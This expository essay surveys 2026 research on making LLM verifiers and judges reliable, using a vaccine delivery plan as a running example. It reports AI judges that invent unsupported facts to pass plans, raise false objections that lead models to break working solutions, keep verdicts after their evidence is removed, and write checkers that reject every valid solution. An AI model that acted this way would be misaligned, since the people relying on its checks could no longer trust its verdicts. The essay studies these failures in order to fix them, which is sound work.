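Developers can require a verifier to quote evidence for its objections or for its passes, but only a requirement on passes acts directly on invented facts. Requiring evidence for objections makes it harder for a verifier to fail the 36-hour vaccine plan on the grounds that vans sometimes break down. But a verifier that passes the 24-hour plan raises no objection, so the rule never applies. If the verifier must quote evidence for a pass, it needs a sentence from the prompt establishing that there is a depot on the road, and the prompt has none.

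### Evidence for objections

Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, varied the information given to a judge while keeping its model and prompt the same. In one test, three judges classified 1,100 claims by whether documents supported them. Their balanced accuracy rose from between 0.565 and 0.587 with the claims alone, where guessing gives 0.5, to between 0.775 and 0.795 when they were also given the documents. Claude Opus 4.8 costs 10 to 17 times as much as Gemini 2.5 Flash, but it did far worse without the documents than Gemini did with them. Using a stronger model is therefore a poor substitute for giving the vaccine verifier the data sheet for the boxes.

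Extra material can also make a judge less accurate. When the judge got the source for a different question, the number of errors it falsely flagged rose from 12.4 to 20.9 per error-free answer. On news summaries, adding a correct sample summary to the original article lowered balanced accuracy from 0.769 to 0.618, because the judge flagged accurate sentences that the sample left out. A reference answer did help on questions with a single right answer. But many different delivery plans can work, just as many different summaries can, so showing the verifier a sample plan might lead it to flag every difference.

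Kumar and colleagues then numbered the sentences of the source and required the judge to cite one for each complaint. False complaints fell from 3.36 to 2.88 per error-free answer, while the share of real errors found fell by only 0.5 percentage points. Nearly three false complaints per error-free answer would still be far too many for a verifier that rejects a plan after one complaint, though the count is high partly because the researchers pooled complaints from three runs. Numbering the sentences may also have reduced false complaints, apart from the citation requirement.

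A rule that requires a verifier to cite the prompt for each objection makes omissions hard to flag. No sentence in the prompt proves that the holding time is missing, so a strict version of the rule would block that objection. The rule would have to let the verifier cite the goal that the missing fact affects.

False objections are most harmful when a model acts on them. Kumar and colleagues had models revise their own answers after feedback from a Gemini judge, then scored the results with a program or an answer key.

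| After one round of revision | Requirements met | Questions answered correctly | Arithmetic solved correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before revision | 84% | 77% | 88% |
| Judge without the requirements or source | 70% | 73% | 85% |
| Judge with them | 88% | 78% | 86% |
| No feedback, only told to revise | 87% | 74% | 69% |
| Perfect report of what failed | 90% | 81% | 91% |

In the first column, feedback from a judge that had seen neither the task nor its requirements led models to fix 90 unmet requirements but break 331 that they had already met. Models that were only told to revise fixed 98 and broke 56. Hiding both the task and its requirements is an extreme case, but in a smaller follow-up where the judge saw the user's request with the specific requirements removed, the share of requirements met still fell by 8 percentage points. A reviewer that sees a plan but not all of its goals could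 similarly lead a planner to abandon a sound plan.

The arithmetic column shows that even asking for a revision without giving any feedback can make results worse. Arithmetic results were also slightly worse after feedback from the fully informed Gemini judge, but feedback from Claude Haiku 4.5, which had the same information, improved results on all three kinds of task.

### Evidence for a pass

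Tomihari and Ichikawa (2026), in *LLM-as-an-Improver*, describe a system that requires evidence for passes as well as failures. A model turns the problem into a list of obligations before it sees any solution. The system then collects the available evidence into a numbered list, and the verifier marks each obligation as satisfied, violated or unknown, citing entries by number. The prompt includes the line "Agent claims are not proof" and an instruction never to infer an event that is not present. If the verifier marks an obligation "satisfied" or "violated" without citing valid evidence, a program changes the mark to "unknown".

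The vaccine plan has three obligations. The correct answers, with the evidence for each, are as follows.

| Obligation | 24-hour boxes | 36-hour boxes | Holding time not given |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 doses reach the clinic | Satisfied: the driver takes all 300 | Satisfied: same evidence | Satisfied: same evidence |
| They arrive by noon on Friday | Satisfied: 04:00 Thursday plus 30 hours is 10:00 Friday | Satisfied: same evidence | Satisfied: same evidence |
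| They never get warmer than 8 °C | Violated: 24 hours is less than 30 | Satisfied: 36 hours is more than 30 | Unknown: no entry gives the figure |

A plan should pass if every obligation is satisfied and fail if any is violated. Otherwise the verdict is undetermined or a conditional pass.

Suppose the verifier marks the temperature obligation as satisfied for the 24-hour boxes because it assumes the driver can change the ice packs at a depot. The verifier has no entry to cite for the depot, so the program changes the answer to "unknown". This prevents the false acceptance, but "unknown" is still the wrong verdict because the plan should fail.

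The verifier could also satisfy the rule by citing a real entry that doesn't support its claim, such as the line about the driver, or by citing the plan itself. If the planner wrote "change the ice packs at the depot", that sentence is evidence that the plan calls for a depot, but not that the depot exists. Whoever builds the list should therefore separate the given facts from the plan's statements.

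The list would also need to include normal conditions, such as the van having fuel. Otherwise, even the 36-hour plan could be judged undetermined.

Tomihari and Ichikawa use the three answers to rank solutions, and never issue an overall pass or fail. Each judgment has a weight

w = g × (1 − u) × (1 − H / log 3),

where g is 1 if the verifier grounds the judgment in evidence and 0 if it doesn't, u is the probability it gives to "unknown", and H is the entropy of its three probabilities, which is highest when they are equal. Each obligation starts with a score, say 0.5. If the verifier gives 80% to "satisfied" and 10% to each of the others, w is about 0.38 and the score rises to about 0.69. Without evidence, w is 0 and the score stays at 0.5, however confident the verifier is.

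In 9 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark, the whole system chose a correct answer more often than a method that only ranks existing solutions. It tied in 4 and did worse in 3. The models were Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3-32B, and the largest gain was 4 percentage points. But the system also writes and ranks repaired solutions, so the gains may have come from the repairs. Tomihari and Ichikawa didn't test the evidence rule on its own or report a false acceptance rate.

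Stronger evidence comes from Sauron, a system that checks whether a citation supports the claim attached to it. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) describes how one model investigates what an agent did and submits claims, each with a pointer to its source. A program checks exact values against the source, and a separate model judges the other claims, seeing only the claim and the cited passage. If the investigator claims that a lookup returned $200 but the record shows $250, the system rejects the claim. Any criterion still unresolved when the budget runs out counts as unmet.

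Sanayei and colleagues tested Sauron on 2,586 human-labelled criteria from 100 tasks done by a personal-assistant agent. With GPT-5.6 Sol, it passed about 3% of the criteria labelled unmet, while the best rival system, Gandalf, passed about 6%. The reported precision implies that Sauron also failed only about 3% of the met criteria, compared with 4–5% for Gandalf, so a strict rule for passes need not cause many false rejections. However, Gandalf couldn't read the record of the agent's actions, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the evidence rule. In a separate test with 637 planted faults, Sauron caught 97% and raised false alarms on 2% of the matching clean cases. It still did better than rivals that could read the full record.

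Sauron checks work that an agent has already done, so the evidence usually exists. The vaccine delivery hasn't happened yet, so a verifier that has only the prompt can't look up the outcome. Sauron's separate citation check would still be useful, because a model given only the depot claim and the line about the driver would probably detect that the line doesn't support the claim.

*Agent-as-a-Verifier* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) adds a critic that reviews the list of checks before anyone runs them. It looks for cases where every check passes but the goal fails, and cases where the goal is met but a check fails. If the vaccine checks covered only packing, departure and arrival, they could all pass even though the boxes stopped keeping the vaccine cold on the road. A check for spare ice packs could fail a successful delivery, because 36-hour boxes don't need any. The system also does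 not verify a result when the only evidence is the agent's own record.

On 36 command-line tasks with both successful and failed attempts, this system chose correctly on 30, compared with 24 for a scoring judge using the same model, gpt-5.6-luna. The comparison may favour this system, because it can tie several attempts for first place, and a task counted as correct if any of them had succeeded.

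### When the evidence doesn't decide the verdict

Offering "unknown" as an answer doesn't ensure that a judge will use it. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) studied judges that could decline to take a side when evidence conflicted. The judges used this option too rarely. On most of the claims where they wrongly took a side, they had already listed the evidence against their verdict in the same reply.

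That is a good reason to have a program apply the rule. In the system described in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026), a verdict of "supported" needs at least one passage that the judge rated as supporting the claim with a confidence of 0.6 or more. The judge must also report that the evidence covers everything in the claim. If either condition fails, the program replaces the verdict with "not enough information". The program relies on the judge's own ratings, though, so it can still accept a wrong verdict if the judge misreads a passage.

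Judges also draw on background knowledge. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) replaced the relevant evidence for 300 claims with passages about other claims. A judge with 9 billion parameters still reached a verdict on 43 claims, 27 of them correctly, and one with 27 billion did so on 21, 17 of them correctly. Because most of these verdicts were correct, the result suggests that the models relied on background knowledge, which works for well-known facts but not for facts about a depot on a particular road. When the larger model audited the smaller one's verdicts, the share of claims that received a verdict fell by 6 percentage points.

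A verifier may therefore quote evidence correctly without using it to reach its verdict. *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation* (2026) found that models often keep their verdict after the supporting evidence is removed. The vaccine plan without a holding time can be used for the same kind of test. If a verifier cites the 36-hour holding time when it is given, but still passes the plan when it is missing, the verdict did not depend on that figure.

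### Writing down suspicions before testing them

A verifier can also look for evidence against a plan. *Action Verification through Conjecture and Refutation for Language Model Agents* (Oh, Heo and colleagues, 2026) describes BlackSwan, a system that checks each action that would change something, such as a payment, before the agent takes it. An agent asked to split a dinner bill among the people who attended, for example, could confirm the amount and the guest list but miss a message in which one guest cancelled.

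BlackSwan first has the model predict what the action will achieve. The model then lists specific ways the action could be wrong, without looking anything up. It tests each suspicion only after the list is fixed, using what it has already seen or new read-only lookups. If the evidence confirms a suspicion, the model has to propose a different action. Fixing the list first prevents the model from raising only the suspicions it expects to dismiss.

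The main test used AppWorld, a set of simulated apps in which agents carry out everyday requests. An agent based on Qwen3.5-27B completed 84.7% of the harder tasks with BlackSwan, compared with 69.8% with the best rival method. Oh and colleagues also varied two parts of the procedure separately, with the model's thinking mode off.

| Question the verifier asks | Answers written down before testing | Answers formed during testing |
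|---|---|---|
| How could this action be wrong? | 81.6% | 72.7% |
| What must hold for it to be right? | 76.0% | 72.6% |

Looking for faults raised the task completion rate by 5.6 percentage points when the model wrote down its suspicions first, but made almost no difference otherwise. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the evidence rule, because every version of the procedure tested its answers against observations. The figures also don't show how many bad actions the verifier let through.

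With three of the four models tested, BlackSwan cost 1.5 to 9.4 times as much as an agent that acted without checks. It rejected 54.4% of the actions it examined, while a competing agent that looked for supporting evidence rejected 8.4%. Many of BlackSwan's rejections may have been right, but each one required another proposal.

For the vaccine plan, the verifier might write down that the boxes could run out before arrival. The boxes last 24 hours and the trip takes 30, so the plan fails. But suppose the planner has added a stop at a depot, and the verifier suspects that the depot doesn't exist. Nothing in the prompt confirms this or rules it out. BlackSwan marks such a suspicion as "deferred" and lets the action go ahead. That makes sense for a possible network failure, which may only become apparent when the agent acts. But if the goal depends on the depot, a plan verifier should return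 "undetermined" unless it can look up whether the depot exists.

### When a record is silent

Genuine evidence can mislead when it is incomplete. Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, asked LLM judges to check answers that cited internet standards. Some answers cited a standard that a newer one had replaced. The judges saw the titles, dates and summaries of both documents, but any statement about the replacement had been removed from the summaries, so the judges usually had to infer the replacement.

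Judges also received a line from a record of replacements. When the record was correct, they caught at least 47 of the 48 outdated citations. The researchers then deleted half of the replacements from the record, so it listed 24 outdated standards as "in force". The table shows how many of these 24 faults each judge caught.

| Judge | Texts only | Record says "in force" | Record says "no replacement recorded" | Same record, labelled unverified | Same record, with a warning |
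|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 6 | 18 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 10 | 24 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 11 | 17 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 5 |

Every judge did worse with the incomplete record than with no record. The result held when the researchers deleted a different random half of the record, although the two halves overlapped. The statement "No replacement recorded" was true but hardly helped. The judges behaved as if they had made the closed-world assumption, which treats anything missing from a record as false, even though this record didn't justify it.

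An "unverified" label, or a warning that the record might omit replacements, restored most of the catches that three of the four judges had lost. Claude had lost only eight, and its improvement wasn't significant after correction for multiple tests. But false alarms also returned. Shah and colleagues included 48 answers that correctly cited an older standard that a newer one had updated but not replaced. With the plain record, GPT-5.5 and Gemini flagged none of them. With the warning, they flagged eight and six, the same as when given only the texts. The warning seems to have made them ignore the record instead of weighing it against the documents.

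Judges could also report a conflict between the record and the documents. Gemini did so for 14 of the 24 faults, but the other three judges each did so for at most three.

This limits what an evidence requirement can do, because a judge could support a false acceptance by quoting "in force". A plan verifier could make the same mistake by citing "no closures recorded" from a road register when the prompt also includes a report of a flooded bridge on the route. A rule for passing plans should require somebody to establish that a record is complete before the verifier treats a missing entry as evidence.

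### Turning the plan into logic

A formal check removes the verifier's judgment from the last step. *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods* had models translate plans into input for NuSMV, a *model checker*, which is a program that determines whether a system can violate a stated property. The translation describes the plan as a *Kripke structure*

K = (S, S₀, R, L),

where S is the set of possible situations, S₀ contains the starting ones, R lists the permitted moves from one situation to another, and L states which facts hold in each. Every action in the plan becomes a move with its preconditions and effects.

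The goal becomes a formula in *linear temporal logic*, which describes how facts change over time. F(delivered) means that the vaccine arrives eventually. In the vaccine example, that formula would pass the 24-hour plan, because it doesn't mention temperature. A better translation is

cold U (delivered ∧ cold ∧ on time),

where U means "until". It requires the vaccine to stay cold until a moment when it has arrived, still cold and on time. NuSMV would reject the 24-hour plan under this formula, but it can't tell whether the translator chose the right one.

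The translation step made verdicts less accurate. On a simplified set of plans from PlanBench, a planning benchmark, GPT-5 was right 99.6% of the time when it judged plans directly and 95.9% when it translated them for NuSMV to check. The second figure leaves out the 6.9% of plans for which the translation didn't run. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 52.1%, with 34.6% of plans left out. The checker didn't make GPT-5's passes more reliable either, since 0.6% of the plans that passed were invalid, compared with 0.4% without it. Some of GPT-5's translations passed even though they didn't fully reflect the plan.

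A formal check still gives a person something precise to inspect. A reader can see whether the translation contains a depot, whereas an assumption in ordinary prose is easier to overlook. The solver results on contracts and LogicGraph's prover also show that the program reasons reliably from whatever translation it is given.

*FCP* (Shashank, 2026) distinguishes *conformance*, whether the work satisfies the formal version of a requirement, from *fidelity*, whether that formal version means what the original text means. A program can often settle conformance but can never settle fidelity. The paper's system, the Formal Context Protocol, has two models independently translate each requirement into a formal version. If the translations disagree, the system finds a concrete case where they give different results and asks the person who wrote the request which translation is right.

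On four hardware designs, checks written by a single model wrongly certified 56 of 244 violated requirements (23%), while the protocol certified none. One translator had turned the rule that users must not add to a full queue into an assumption that they never do, so two of its checks could never fail. This resembles the vaccine verifier's error, because a translator that wrote "assume the boxes stay cold" would let a program prove that the 24-hour plan works. The protocol caught the hardware error because it tests whether a check can fail at all and compares the check with the other translation.

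The protocol required a lot of human review. On correct designs, it accepted only 31 of 104 formal requirements without referring them to a person.

Two translators can also share a mistake. One request described a gift card with a limit of $500 and a $5 bonus for loading $100 or more. The program had to reject any load that would take the card over the limit, but the request didn't specify whether the bonus counted. Under a literal reading, the program should accept a load of $495.01 onto an empty card because the load itself is under $500, even though the bonus then takes the balance to $500.01. Both translators, and three models that wrote the program, assumed that the bonus counted and that the program should therefore reject the load. Because the translations and the programs agreed, the protocol certified three programs that violated the literal rule.

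Shashank responded by adding another translator and telling it to interpret the ambiguous phrase in a way no other translator had. Across ten programming tasks, this removed the three false certificates but also withheld 12 of the 87 correct ones. A narrower rule, written after he saw those results, withheld only three correct ones. For the vaccine plan, two translators might both assume that the 8 °C limit ends at delivery. A third could write a version in which the limit applies until a nurse has given the final dose, and the clinic could say which one it meant.

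### Written checks that reject sound work

A check that fails every plan never accepts an invented fact, and models often write such checks. *VerifierBench* found that models' checking programs often reject valid solutions. In detailed records for nine of the models, 88–96% of these false rejections came from programs that rejected every solution to a task.

In one task, an agent had to handle a customer's request to close a credit card. The rules allowed it to look up the customer's past disputes. GPT-6 Astra wrote a checker that left this lookup off its list of permitted operations, so the checker rejected all nine valid solutions. Another checker had to count the office items in an order, but its keyword list didn't include "Headphones", so it counted two items instead of three and also rejected all nine valid solutions.

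Each of these checkers relied on an unsupported assumption, but one that counted against the solution. The models had tried out their checkers without finding the fault. The researchers examined 16 of the faulty checkers. In eight cases, the model had tested the checker only on solutions that the faulty condition happened to allow. In the other eight, it had never seen the checker accept a correct solution. The researchers chose these 16 cases to explain the failures, so the sample doesn't show how common each cause is.

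*VerifierBench* suggests testing a checker on correct solutions that differ from one another, though it didn't measure how much this helps. For the vaccine delivery, a developer could give the checker the 36-hour plan, a plan that uses 24-hour boxes in a refrigerated van, and the original 24-hour plan. A good checker would pass the first two and fail the last. A checker that accepts only boxes rated for at least 30 hours would wrongly reject the plan with the refrigerated van.
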